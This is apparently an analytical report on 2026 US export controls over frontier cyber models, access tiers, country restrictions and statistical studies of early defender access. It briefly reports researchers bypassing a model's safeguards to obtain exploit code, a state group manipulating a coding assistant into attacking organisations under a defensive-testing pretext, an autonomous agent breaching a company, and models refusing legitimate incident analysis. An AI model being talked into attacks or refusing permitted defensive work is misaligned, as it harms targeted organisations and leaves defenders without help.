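The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic tested other models on the same tasks and found that weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself while trying to get its product back on sale. If the results are correct, an attacker would have gained little from the gap the researchers found in the safeguards.

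Officials may have had other reasons. Financial Express' *US allows Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for ‘trusted partners’* reports a fear that military or intelligence agencies in China, Russia and elsewhere could use or reverse-engineer the models. A TechYes news summary relays Semafor's report, which the White House hadn't confirmed, that a China-linked group may already have had access to Mythos. The reason matters because a better filter can stop the technique in the Amazon report but does much less to stop a foreign intelligence service with an approved login.

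### The legal basis

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that one company needs a licence for a particular export. According to Just Security, the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier case of the United States using export controls against a particular frontier AI model. The government didn't publish the letter, but Bloomberg did, four days later.

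Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two provisions behind the controls. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the Commerce Department require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military-intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

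For users inside the United States, the order relied on the idea of a "deemed export". Giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country.

To apply this to someone typing questions into Claude, the department had to claim that the model itself was controlled technology, that answering a question "released" that technology, and that a rule about particular countries justified a worldwide restriction. Lawyers questioned all three claims.

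Release may be the weakest of them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sees only the model's answers, not its weights, design or source code. Mayer Brown cites the department's advice from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely isn't an export when no technology or source code is transferred. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that Congress doubts the department already can.

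The government could answer that access to a model can amount to a transfer of technology, because a rival laboratory can copy the model's abilities by distillation. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this. Harvard Law Review compares the argument with the treatment of ordinary software. The rules don't treat giving a foreign national a finished program as a deemed export, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. The copying argument also applies much better to a laboratory that sends millions of requests than to a hospital analyst who sends 50.

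Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking ability gave the government a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. But it found no precedent for the worldwide restriction, which used that worry to require a licence for every foreigner, whatever their country or purpose.

Several parties opposed the order. In a letter of 18 June, published as Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), members of Congress called it a significant new use of export controls that raised questions for the wider industry. More than 100 security and technology executives, from companies including Google, Adobe and Zoom, asked the government to lift the ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. They argued that the ban took the best models away from defenders and that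 no real risk justified it. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

The Commerce Department withdrew the requirement a week after the lawsuit. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter of 30 June, which covered both exports and deemed exports. The withdrawal ended the restriction but did not settle whether the government could impose another. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could instead publish a control with technical thresholds for all developers. Foreign customers would then know in advance which models might be affected.

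### Who got access back

Access returned in stages, and foreign partners waited longest for Mythos.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use the models |
|---|---|
| 12 June | No customers; Anthropic switches off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 worldwide |
| 26 June | The government exempts more than 100 organisations from the licence rule for Mythos 5 |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide; Mythos 5 is back only at approved US organisations |
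| By September | ENISA is testing Mythos 5, but doesn't have the newer Mythos 5.1 |
| 6 October | Organisations and individuals can apply for Mythos models through the CVP |

The June exemption covered organisations on an unpublished list called Annex A and their foreign employees. A Canadian engineer at a company on the list could therefore use Mythos 5 again, but a Canadian company not on the list could not. Financial Express expected approved Indian organisations to regain access. But according to DW, Anthropic described the organisations regaining access as American ones "that operate and defend critical infrastructure".

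India asked the US government for assurances that it wouldn't cut off access without warning again. S. Krishnan, the senior official at India's electronics and IT ministry, came away with the impression that the US intended to keep access stable for countries it trusts. That impression gives a bank in Mumbai little basis for planning, particularly because the June order made no exception for allies.

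Lifting the controls didn't immediately restore foreign partners' access. On 30 June, Anthropic was still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 to the remaining domestic and international Glasswing partners. It's unclear whether the foreign partners could use the older Mythos Preview in the meantime. Anthropic had said its other models were unaffected but didn't name Preview.

Invited partners could wait months for working access. Anthropic invited ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, around the start of June. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that the two sides spent months arguing over the nature and scope of the access, on top of the delay from the export order. By the time ENISA was testing Mythos 5, for defensive use only, Anthropic had released its successor, Mythos 5.1. An insider told the press that the UK's AI Security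 Institute didn't get Mythos 5.1 either, although it had been among the first foreign bodies to test the original.

The settlement also strengthened the US government's position. Bove (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described two weeks of work with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests. Anthropic trained a new filter for users everywhere. It says the filter blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but the filter also interrupts more harmless coding work. Anthropic also promised the US government, and no other government, that designated officials would get expanded early access to future models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, so that they could test the models and their safeguards.

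### American reviews and Anthropic's reasons for refusal

Since October, the US government's most visible role has been reviewing applications for Specialized Access, the CVP's top tier. Anthropic says it is working with the government to make more organisations eligible, in the United States and abroad. Anthropic doesn't say which agency takes part in the reviews, what that agency looks at, or whether it can veto an applicant.

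Government review of applications could be awkward for the organisations outside the United States with the best reasons to apply. A European grid operator, for example, might have to describe sensitive tests of its own network in an application that a foreign government helps to review. Anthropic doesn't specify how much of the application it shares.

Glasswing members are exempt from reapproval, which should help the foreign organisations that joined in June, but Anthropic hasn't said how many of them have received the newer Mythos models.

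Anthropic doesn't mention government reviews for the two lower tiers, so a foreign organisation may be able to get a Mythos model without such a review. Anthropic can still refuse an organisation because of where it operates. Its published reasons include the local legal and regulatory environment and the risk that someone diverts the capabilities to another use or compels the organisation to give up its access.

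An applicant can fix a weak login or supply a missing certificate, but it can't change its country's laws. Suppose a country requires security firms to report every unpatched flaw to a ministry that also runs hacking operations. An honest firm there could pass every identity check and still have to hand over the flaws it found with Mythos. Anthropic doesn't name the countries it considers risky or describe the laws that concern it, so a rejected firm may not learn whether its location was the reason.

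### Regional limits on Daybreak

OpenAI says that Daybreak "isn’t available in every region" and that it can't approve accounts for which the programme is unavailable. It attributes this to its current identity-verification and eligibility requirements. People with such accounts can still use ChatGPT, and OpenAI says it may add regions later.

OpenAI's troubleshooting guide for Daybreak doesn't list the excluded regions. It singles out only the United Arab Emirates, as a place where customers can't choose to have one model, GPT-6.1 Terra, do its processing. OpenAI explains that this restriction applies to where the computers are, not where the user is.

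An applicant may therefore discover the problem only after starting to apply. Anthropic at least tells foreign organisations what kinds of risk it considers, but neither company tells them which countries are eligible.

OpenAI was quicker than Anthropic to work with the European Union. HWSW reports that by the time ENISA was invited to join Glasswing, OpenAI had been cooperating with the EU for about a month under what OpenAI called the EU Cyber Action Plan. The plan's stated aim, to "democratise" access to defensive tools for trusted organisations, addressed European complaints about Glasswing. HWSW doesn't report how many European organisations received a restricted model through the plan.

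### The security case for restricting by country

Identity checks depend on government-issued documents. An ordinary criminal has trouble getting genuine ones, but an intelligence service can give an agent a real passport, enter a front company in the official register and rent it an office. A better document scanner won't catch such an applicant, because the papers are genuine.

Choosing honest applicants does not help if their government can force them to cooperate. If a developer approves 50 reputable firms in such a country, the country's security services have 50 firms they can ask for access. Each firm may have excellent controls against thieves and dishonest employees, but few companies can refuse a lawful order or warn a foreign supplier about it.

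Misuse is also harder to punish across borders. A developer can close a foreign account, but it may never recover damages or see anyone prosecuted. If a state has used the account to find flaws in another country's power grid, closing it afterwards achieves little.

*Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (Gorsky, 2026) describes an operation in which attackers posed as defenders. Anthropic detected it in September 2025 and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group got Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to cooperate by claiming to do authorised defensive testing, then used it against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. The model did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work. A more capable model could do much more for the same group, which could also use the model's answers to train a replacement that no American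 company could switch off.

Some Americans add a strategic argument. Brad Medairy, who runs national cybersecurity at the contractor Booz Allen, argues in Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) that finding software flaws is a clear American advantage worth keeping. His company works for the US government, so he has an interest in that conclusion, but a government would reasonably want to fix its own systems before an adversary gets the same tool. In the announcement, dated 30 November, Anthropic made Mythos 5.2 available in a cloud region that US citizens operate for the US public sector.

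Together these points make a good case for refusing access in countries whose governments run hostile cyber operations and can compel local companies to help. They also justify some caution about neighbouring countries, because a front company can register wherever the checks are weakest.

The security concern doesn't justify the June order. The order treated a Belgian payments network the same as a Russian intelligence service, and it kept Anthropic's own foreign engineers away from the models they were supposed to make safer. The regulation it cited concerned particular countries, and an order limited to those countries would have addressed most of the security concern.

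Country rules also miss some risks. The people who got into Mythos Preview in April reportedly did so through one of Anthropic's suppliers, and limiting which countries' customers may apply wouldn't have prevented that.

Earlier export rules also show how restrictions can hurt defenders. In 2013, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among countries on arms and dual-use exports, added intrusion software to their control lists. In *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) write that such controls hindered researchers who wanted to share information about flaws across borders or take part in international bug bounties. After researchers and large vendors protested, the United States declined to adopt the original wording, and negotiators narrowed it to allow harmless security work. Rules for AI models could include similar exceptions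 from the start.

### The argument that Africa's exclusion is structural

Gorsky presented his paper in Addis Ababa in late June, while the export order was still in force. He argues that Africa can't build or operate a frontier model and couldn't obtain the strongest ones from their makers. He thinks better applications wouldn't fix this, because the exclusion comes from two "locks".

The gating lock is the developer's control over who gets the model. Gorsky treats Glasswing as a decision that a private American company made under American strategic conditions and that no African policy could change. The vendor lock comes from equipment already in place. Gorsky cites an estimate that Huawei built 70% of Africa's 4G networks. Western governments restrict Huawei, so the company that best knows much of the continent's infrastructure is excluded from the programmes that could help secure it.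 African states can reconsider their suppliers, but replacing a national network takes years.

By his figures, Nigeria had 8,352 cybersecurity professionals in 2023, the latest year with national counts, and the United States had 482,985. Based on rough population figures, that is about one for every 27,000 Nigerians and one for every 700 Americans.

The paper dates the start of the Mythos programme to autumn 2025, but Anthropic announced it in April 2026. It also states as fact that no African organisation was a member, but nobody outside Anthropic could confirm this while most members were unnamed. The Financial Times list is consistent with the claim but can't prove it.

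Since October's changes, a bank in Nairobi can apply to the CVP without an invitation, and Anthropic's instructions don't exclude African countries by name. Access is therefore less restricted than Gorsky described. He was right that Anthropic controls it, however, since the company opened the programme and could narrow it again. His claim that no African policy could affect the outcome now looks too strong. If Anthropic refuses applicants partly because of laws that compel companies to give up access, a government can improve its companies' chances by changing those laws.

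Being allowed to apply is still a long way from being able to use the model:

| Requirement | What the rules allow | What may stop a bank in Nairobi |
|---|---|---|
| Applying | Organisations can apply to the CVP without an invitation | Anthropic may refuse because of the legal environment or the risk of diversion |
| Paying | Any paid plan, or an account with billing set up | Mythos 5.2 costs the same as for a rich bank, and there are fewer subsidies |
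| Proving skill, for Red Team Access | Recognised certificates, public research or an internal test report | Fewer local specialists who hold the certificates |
| Using the results | No formal limit | Too few people to check reports and repair flaws |
| Keeping access | Lasts unless Anthropic narrows or withdraws it | Another American export order |

The credentials Anthropic accepts from testing firms slightly favour rich countries. Two of the accreditations on its list, CHECK and FedRAMP 3PAO, belong to British and American government schemes. But Anthropic also accepts a CVE credit for finding a software flaw instead of an accreditation, and a firm in Lagos can earn one on the same terms as a firm in London.

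Subsidies favour the United States even more. Anthropic's credits for local public bodies, reported by StateScoop, go only to American ones, and OpenAI's subsidised access also starts in the United States. Foreign municipalities that are just as short of money and staff have to find support from other sources.

Gorsky's argument is therefore stronger on practical access than on formal eligibility. Opening the application form removes one obstacle for a bank that can already afford the model and the staff to use it, but it does very little for a country where hardly anyone is available to use the model.

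### Choices for an excluded country

Countries outside these programmes can protect themselves in several ways, and since June they have had a new reason to ask which of these would still work after a sudden US order.

| Choice | What the country gets | Main difficulty | If Washington cut off the models again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings from partners | Details of known flaws | Someone with access must choose to share them | Past findings remain useful; new ones may stop |
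| Patches | Repaired software | Staff must install them promptly | Published patches still work |
| Vendors' products | Scanning or protection without direct access to the model | Cost and a poor fit with local systems | May fail if the product calls the restricted model |
| Open-weight models | A model on the country's own computers | Hardware, electricity and skilled staff | Downloaded copies keep working |
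| Domestic development | Control over the model and its users | Years of work and a great deal of money | Continues, unless it depends on restricted American technology |

Receiving shared findings takes little effort, and Anthropic's looser confidentiality policy allows partners to pass them on. But partners look mainly at the software they make or use themselves, so their findings won't cover a tax system written for one African government.

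A regional body could do better by getting access to a model and scanning its members' systems. But ordinary CVP approval wouldn't be enough, so an African incident-response centre that wanted to help 20 governments would have to apply to run a managed service.

Gorsky recommends joining existing arrangements for sharing threat intelligence (information about attackers and their methods). He notes that coordinated enforcement across Africa has dismantled thousands of fraud operations within months. Threat intelligence helps defenders recognise an attack, but it doesn't reveal unknown flaws in their code.

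Patches reach the most people, in every country. But attackers can use them to find the old flaws, so a country that installs patches slowly may be in more danger after publication than before. As Mythos finds more flaws, there are more patches to install, and Nigeria's 8,352 professionals have to keep up with the same flow as the half million in the United States. A poor country may gain more safety by paying people to install updates than by getting access to the model that found the flaws.

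A country can use products from approved vendors instead of running the model itself. ArmorCode, a security vendor in the CVP, told SecurityBrief US that its verified access gives customers a more accurate picture of their risks, though this is a sales claim. Gorsky warns that defensive tools trained on other countries' data and languages often work poorly in Africa. He is particularly worried about mobile money, where attackers use forged documents and synthetic faces to get past customer checks. Products that scan code should have less of this problem, since programming errors are the same in every country.

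Vendors' products may also stop working without warning, and a foreign customer may not know which model its security product uses until that happens. Greenberg Traurig advised companies in June to find every tool that sent requests to the banned models and be ready to block or reroute it. A customer can still use a report that a testing firm delivered before the cutoff.

Open-weight models avoid that dependence, because no developer or government can withdraw a copy someone has already downloaded. Gorsky says the Chinese models he discusses match Western ones on well-defined coding tasks at far lower cost but don't lead in the hardest reasoning. Happe and colleagues cite research suggesting that even small models can be competitive at penetration testing.

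Running an AI model takes computers and electricity. Africa has under 1% of the world's data-centre capacity but 18% of its population, according to Gorsky. A bank could rent computers abroad, but another company or government could then cut off the service. A small model on local machines may be better for work that has to continue through a political dispute.

Attackers can download the same models whether or not local defenders are ready, so a country left out of Glasswing can still be attacked. Happe and colleagues report that someone used an open-source tool to autonomously hack Thailand's Ministry of Finance in 2026. Thailand wasn't on the Financial Times list.

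European researchers have made a similar complaint, though from richer countries. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, accepts that a delay before open models catch up can give defenders time to prepare. But it objects that Glasswing's early access went to companies already large enough to be included, such as Amazon, Apple and Nvidia.

The European Union has more bargaining power than most excluded countries. CEPS points out that the EU's AI Act applies to foreign companies that place models on the European market, and few developers want to lose that market. The Commission and ENISA are also preparing a common plan for structured access to advanced models, including a secure testing platform that they aim to have ready by the end of 2026. Smaller countries could also negotiate as a group, though a regional bloc in Africa or South-East Asia has less to offer a developer.

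The June order also revived interest outside the United States in building domestic models. Tarre (2026), in *Anthropic lifts export curbs as AI sovereignty fears grow*, reports that AI founders and government advisers expected the order to have lasting effects because it had shown how quickly a political decision could interrupt access to closed models.

Developing AI domestically would give a country the most control, but few countries have the money and electricity to do it. Private investment in AI in the United States reached $285.9 billion in 2025, according to Gorsky. African AI start-ups raised about $14 million in the second quarter of that year. Ethiopia's power stations can generate roughly 9,500 megawatts, less than the 10,000 megawatts planned for OpenAI's Stargate data centres.

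Gorsky's main objection is that a national laboratory founded in response to Glasswing couldn't be ready in time. Anthropic forecast in June that rivals would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, which puts the danger between December 2026 and June 2027. Gorsky therefore favours using what already exists: shared threat intelligence, European governance frameworks, and partnerships with the companies that hold the models. The partnerships are the hardest to get, and they would still leave African users exposed to an order like the one in June.

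## Whether a head start for chosen defenders works

A head start helps only if the chosen defenders and their customers patch flaws before attackers get another model good enough for the attacks they want to make. A partner has to find a flaw, confirm that it's real, write a fix and release it, and then its customers have to install it. A software maker that finds 500 flaws in April gains little from early access if most of its customers don't update until the following spring.

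Defenders outside the programme bear part of the cost, because they have to wait as well.

### Who has to wait

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models this problem with two waiting times, both of which start when a developer restricts a model:

- *T*<sub>S</sub> is the time until sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminal groups, can use an adequate substitute.
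- *T*<sub>D</sub> is the time until ordinary defenders outside the programme can use one.

Well-funded attackers can steal a model, copy it by distillation, buy access through an intermediary or use a comparable foreign model. A small hospital can do few of these things, and some are illegal. A restriction may therefore delay the hospital longer than it delays a foreign intelligence service.

Commey assumes that each group gets a substitute at a constant rate, written *λ*<sub>S</sub> for the attackers and *λ*<sub>D</sub> for the defenders. A group that has already waited a year is therefore no more likely to succeed tomorrow than a group that started today. The average wait is one divided by the rate, so Commey's illustrative rates of 0.95 per year for attackers and 0.70 for defenders give average waits of 1.05 and 1.43 years.

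His first proposition compares how long each group has a substitute while the restriction lasts. For either group *i*:

*A*<sub>i</sub> = *λ*<sub>i</sub> / (*ρ* × (*λ*<sub>i</sub> + *ρ*))

*A*<sub>i</sub> is the expected discounted time with a substitute, and *ρ* is the discount rate, which sets how quickly later years lose weight. The imbalance, *A*<sub>S</sub> − *A*<sub>D</sub>, favours attackers exactly when *λ*<sub>S</sub> is greater than *λ*<sub>D</sub>. With Commey's rates and a discount rate of 0.35, *A*<sub>S</sub> is 2.09 and *A*<sub>D</sub> is 1.90, so the imbalance favours attackers by 0.18 discounted years, or about two months.

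This doesn't prove the developer should release the model to everyone. Petty criminals have almost no way to get a substitute, so a public release would give them nearly all the model's power at once, and nobody can recall downloaded weights. A model may also be more useful for attack than for defence. In one of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but a release still helps attackers more because the model is five times as useful to them.

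Commey assumes that the developer keeps to its announced policy, that a group either has the capability or doesn't, and that each group's rate is constant and independent of the other's. The independence assumption fits open-weight models poorly, because attackers and defenders can download a model on the same day a laboratory publishes it. The gap between them then depends on how quickly each can put the model to use.

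He also compares complete policies by adding up their benefits and harms. With his main set of inputs, the best policy is early access for selected defenders followed by public release after 1.72 years, which scores slightly better than immediately releasing open weights with safeguards. But across the 2,048 combinations of inputs he tries, open weights with safeguards win in 43.6%, early access for defenders in 31.3%, permanent control in 18.3% and nearly unrestricted weights in 6.8%. These shares depend heavily on the ranges he chose. Permanent control wins in 7.7% of combinations when he narrows the ranges and in 32.3% when he widens them. He didn't estimate any of the inputs from data, so the model is more useful for deciding what to measure than for choosing a policy.

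### The 182 days before the tiers opened

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 and opened Mythos models to applicants through the Cyber Verification Program on 6 October, 182 days later. Another of Commey's propositions gives the chance that partners have protection in place before the window closes and before attackers have a substitute:

*P* = *μ* / (*μ* + *λ*<sub>S</sub>) × (1 − *e*<sup>−(*μ* + *λ*<sub>S</sub>)*τ*</sup>)

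Here *τ* is the length of the window and *μ* is the rate at which partners put protection in place, so they take 1/*μ* on average to go from receiving the model to having fixes installed. The fraction is the chance that partners would beat the attackers if there were no deadline. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

The table applies this formula to a window of 182 days. The average times are invented, to show how the result changes.

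| Partners' average time to install fixes | Attackers get a substitute after 90 days on average | After 180 days | After 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 75% | 86% | 92% |
| 90 days | 49% | 63% | 74% |
| 365 days | 18% | 26% | 32% |

Faster repair matters more here than a longer delay for attackers. If attackers need 180 days on average, cutting the partners' repair time from 365 days to 90 raises their chance of finishing in time from 26% to 63%. Doubling the attackers' time to about a year then adds only 11 points. If partners need 365 days and attackers need 180, even a permanent restriction would give partners only a 33% chance.

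The window's end date is debatable. In Commey's model it ends with a public release, and Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public after 63 days. Using that date lowers the 74% in the table to 47%. But Fable's safeguards block much of the work an attacker wants, so partners kept some of their advantage. When the CVP opened, partners lost their advantage over approved applicants, but attackers did not gain access to Mythos. A partner that finished its repairs on day 200 could still have been in time.

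The next table shows how the restriction affects everyone else by comparing it with giving the model to everybody on the first day. It keeps the partners' average at 90 days, and the delays are averages within the same 182-day window.

| Case | Attackers' average wait for a substitute | Other defenders' average wait | Partners' chance of being in time | Delay to attackers | Delay to other defenders |
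|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly helps partners | 365 days | 30 days | 74% | 143 days | 30 days |
| Helps partners and delays other defenders | 365 days | 365 days | 74% | 143 days | 143 days |
| Only delays other defenders | None; they already have one | 365 days | 0% | 0 days | 143 days |

The first case might arise if a rival developer offered an equally good model to any verified defender within a month. The second is closer to the usual argument for Glasswing, in which a bank outside the programme gets the model no sooner than criminals do but benefits from its suppliers' patches. In the last case, partners can still repair their software, but they could also have done so under a general release, which would have given the bank the model too.

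Even then, a restriction might keep the model from petty criminals. Attackers don't all get substitutes at the same time, so the same restriction can hold back one group but not another. Some people don't need a substitute because they can get into the restricted model itself, as outsiders did with Mythos Preview on its launch day.

### How close the substitutes are

In July the UK AI Security Institute reported that the leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Commey notes that the institute's internal tests between January and September 2025 had shown a gap of six to ten months. The newer figure is based on two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4, released in April, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June.

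If a model matching Mythos Preview appears four to seven months after Glasswing's launch, it would arrive between early August and early November 2026. That would put attackers near the 180-day column. But the lag was measured on earlier models and may not hold for one that was a large jump over its predecessors. Part of the institute's evidence also came from only a handful of simulated attacks.

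Results from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American government's testing centre, show how large the jump was. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, cites its scores on ExploitBench, which measures the share of attack goals a model achieves when it develops exploits in a controlled setting:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 |
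| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4 |

GLM-5.2 was thus well short of a full substitute in the middle of the year, though it may still have been good enough for an attacker with a modest target. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released 16 days after Glasswing began, reached about 70% of Mythos Preview's score, but an attacker would have had to get around the public version's safeguards. On another test, built from 898 real flaws, Mythos Preview produced working exploits for 157 and GPT-5.5 for 120. Commey's all-or-nothing assumption leaves out such differences.

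Cost also affects who can use a substitute. The UK institute estimated that a simulated attack using 100 million tokens would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at advertised prices. An attacker who needs many attempts may prefer a weaker model such as DeepSeek V4-Pro, at about a seventieth of the price of Claude Opus.

In June, Anthropic forecast that many rivals would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. That is 239 to 421 days after Glasswing's launch, so the 365-day column is the closest match. But the forecast is about many companies, and an attacker needs only one suitable model. A rival having such a model also doesn't necessarily mean attackers can use it, because it may have safeguards, as OpenAI's models do.

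Open-weight models can shorten the wait for defenders too. When an autonomous AI agent broke into the model-sharing company Hugging Face in July, the company's staff wanted AI help to analyse more than 17,000 recorded attacker events. Commey reports that commercial models refused because the material contained real attack commands, and the team finished the work with GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Hugging Face had the skill and computers to do this, but many defenders don't. The developer of Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, recommends at least 64 specialised AI chips to run it, which a state agency can afford much more easily than a county hospital.

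### A study of thirteen Glasswing firms

Mosk used public records to test what the head start achieved. Once a flaw becomes public, it usually gets an entry in the CVE catalogue that lists the date, the affected product and often the finder's name. He collected all 176,384 entries published between January 2024 and October 2026, and added 720 flaws that appeared only in China's national database.

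The main analysis covers October 2025 to September 2026, six months on either side of the launch. It follows 13 Glasswing firms: the eleven outside launch partners, Anthropic, and IBM, which joined in May. The comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei, Lenovo and the router maker Tenda. Anthropic had barred Chinese-controlled companies from all its models since September 2025, so none could join Glasswing.

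The method, called difference-in-differences, compares the growth of the two groups. If Chinese firms' disclosures had risen by 10% and Glasswing firms' by 140%, the method would attribute a rise of about 118% to access, because 2.4 divided by 1.1 is 2.18. Mosk's equation is:

log(1 + *N*<sub>it</sub>) = *α*<sub>i</sub> + *δ*<sub>t</sub> + *β* × (Glasswing<sub>i</sub> × Post<sub>t</sub>) + *ε*<sub>it</sub>

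*N*<sub>it</sub> is the number of flaws firm *i* disclosed in month *t*. The term *α*<sub>i</sub> accounts for lasting differences between firms, *δ*<sub>t</sub> accounts for whatever affected all firms that month, and *ε*<sub>it</sub> is the unexplained remainder. Glasswing<sub>i</sub> × Post<sub>t</sub> equals one for a Glasswing firm once it has access and zero otherwise, so *β* measures the effect of access. Mosk estimates *β* at 0.784, which means disclosures rose to about 2.2 times the level he would have expected without access.

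| Outcome for Glasswing firms | Comparison group | Estimate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed per month | Chinese firms | Up about 120%, or 36 more per firm | 95% interval from 46% to 229% |
| High-impact flaws disclosed per month | Chinese firms | Up about 150%, or 23 more per firm | Significant at the 1% level |
| Flaws disclosed per month, up to May 2026 | 26 large non-Chinese firms | Up about 40% | Significant only at the 10% level with the usual standard errors |
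| Flaws disclosed after an imaginary launch in April 2025 | Chinese firms | Down 3% | Not distinguishable from zero |
| Share of flaws exploited within one month | Chinese firms | Down 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4% | Significant at the 5% level |
| Share of flaws exploited within three months | 26 large non-Chinese firms | Down 1.2 percentage points, from 1.9% | Significant at the 5% level |
| Number of flaws exploited within three months | 26 large non-Chinese firms | No clear change | Too imprecise to rule out a moderate change |

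The extra disclosures went beyond minor bugs and old reports. They included flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks. The median time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22, which suggests that the increase came more from new discoveries than from a backlog.

Software makers also kept up with repairing flaws that outsiders reported through the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys flaws from researchers and passes them to vendors. The estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions, which pass fixes on to users, still shipped them after a median of one day. But Mosk could measure these times only for flaws that somebody had fixed or disclosed, and he couldn't see whether users installed the fixes.

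He also followed 7,237 outside researchers who had received credit for a flaw in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there than researchers without that background. They reported about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese firms, so some of the benefit may have spread to companies outside the programme. The numbers per person are small. The researchers most focused on Glasswing firms each reported about one fewer flaw in those firms' code every two years, and part of the decline may have begun before the launch.

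### How far the study isolates the head start

For an excluded American or European firm, the comparison with the 26 large non-Chinese firms is more relevant than the one with Chinese firms. Chinese firms had no legitimate access to any Anthropic model, including Fable 5 after its public release, whereas a German software maker could use the public models throughout. Compared with the non-Chinese firms, the estimated rise is only 40%, over two months.

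Some of Mosk's 26 comparison firms may also have had access. Cloudflare is one of them, but Anthropic cited it as an example when describing its partners' results in May. It was probably among the 40-odd members that Anthropic didn't name at the launch, and other comparison firms may have been too. If comparison firms did have access, the 40% figure understates its effect.

Other problems could make the estimate too high. Anthropic chose firms with large security teams, which may have been about to find more flaws anyway. Mosk finds no clear sign of this before access began, and the test with an imaginary launch a year earlier shows no effect. However, when he allows for a separate change in February, the month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the estimated effect of Mythos falls from about 120% to about 63%. This adjustment may be too large, because it also removes part of the rise in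 March, when partners already had Mythos Preview.

Some of the growth in credited discoveries at Glasswing firms also had little to do with their early access to Mythos. The average firm's own team went from about 4 a month to 32, as one would expect if Mythos was responsible. But credited outsiders, who had no access to Mythos, went from 18 to 54. Mosk found that most of this increase came from people with no credits in 2024. They may have been using public AI models, or big American products may have attracted more attention.

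Thirteen firms is also a small sample for this kind of statistics, but the rise relative to Chinese firms holds in several tests designed for small groups and when Mosk leaves out any one Glasswing firm. He also checked whether Chinese authorities had begun to withhold flaws after the launch, which would have inflated the result. Chinese disclosures rose from 157 a month to 193, though the authorities could still have kept some flaws out of every public database.

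Early access probably helped these firms find and publish more flaws. The headline figure of 120% makes the size of their advantage over firms with ordinary access to AI look much more certain than it is.

### From candidates to patches

Anthropic reported on 22 May that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month across his 13 firms. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic's includes other partners, and companies normally wait for a fix before they publish. But the difference suggests that most of the flaws partners found early on were still unfixed or undisclosed.

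Anthropic gave more detail about its own scans of over 1,000 open-source projects. The model had produced 23,019 candidate flaws, of which it rated 6,202 as high or critical. The numbers shrank quickly after that:

| Stage for high- or critical-severity flaws, 22 May | Number |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
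| Confirmed as real and as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Some of the 530 went to maintainers without a prior check, at the maintainers' request, so that row isn't a strict subset of the one above it. Anthropic gave three explanations for the small number of patches. Most reports were less than 90 days old, the usual time allowed for a repair. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. Many maintainers were also overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

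In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Schneier complains that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic wouldn't release the details. Anthropic can reasonably withhold details of unpatched flaws, but the lack of patches is a serious problem for any claim about a head start. Schneier also rejects the common belief that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. The American test results don't settle this, because they measure skill at writing exploits rather than finding flaws.

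Later records show slow progress. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, examined Anthropic's public ledger almost five months after the launch. By then Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings, but only 2,736 were in the ledger, with 202 marked as fixed and 245 as withdrawn. Anthropic's dashboard gave a higher count of 421 patched, or 1.6% of all claimed findings, and Garrity couldn't reconcile the two counts.

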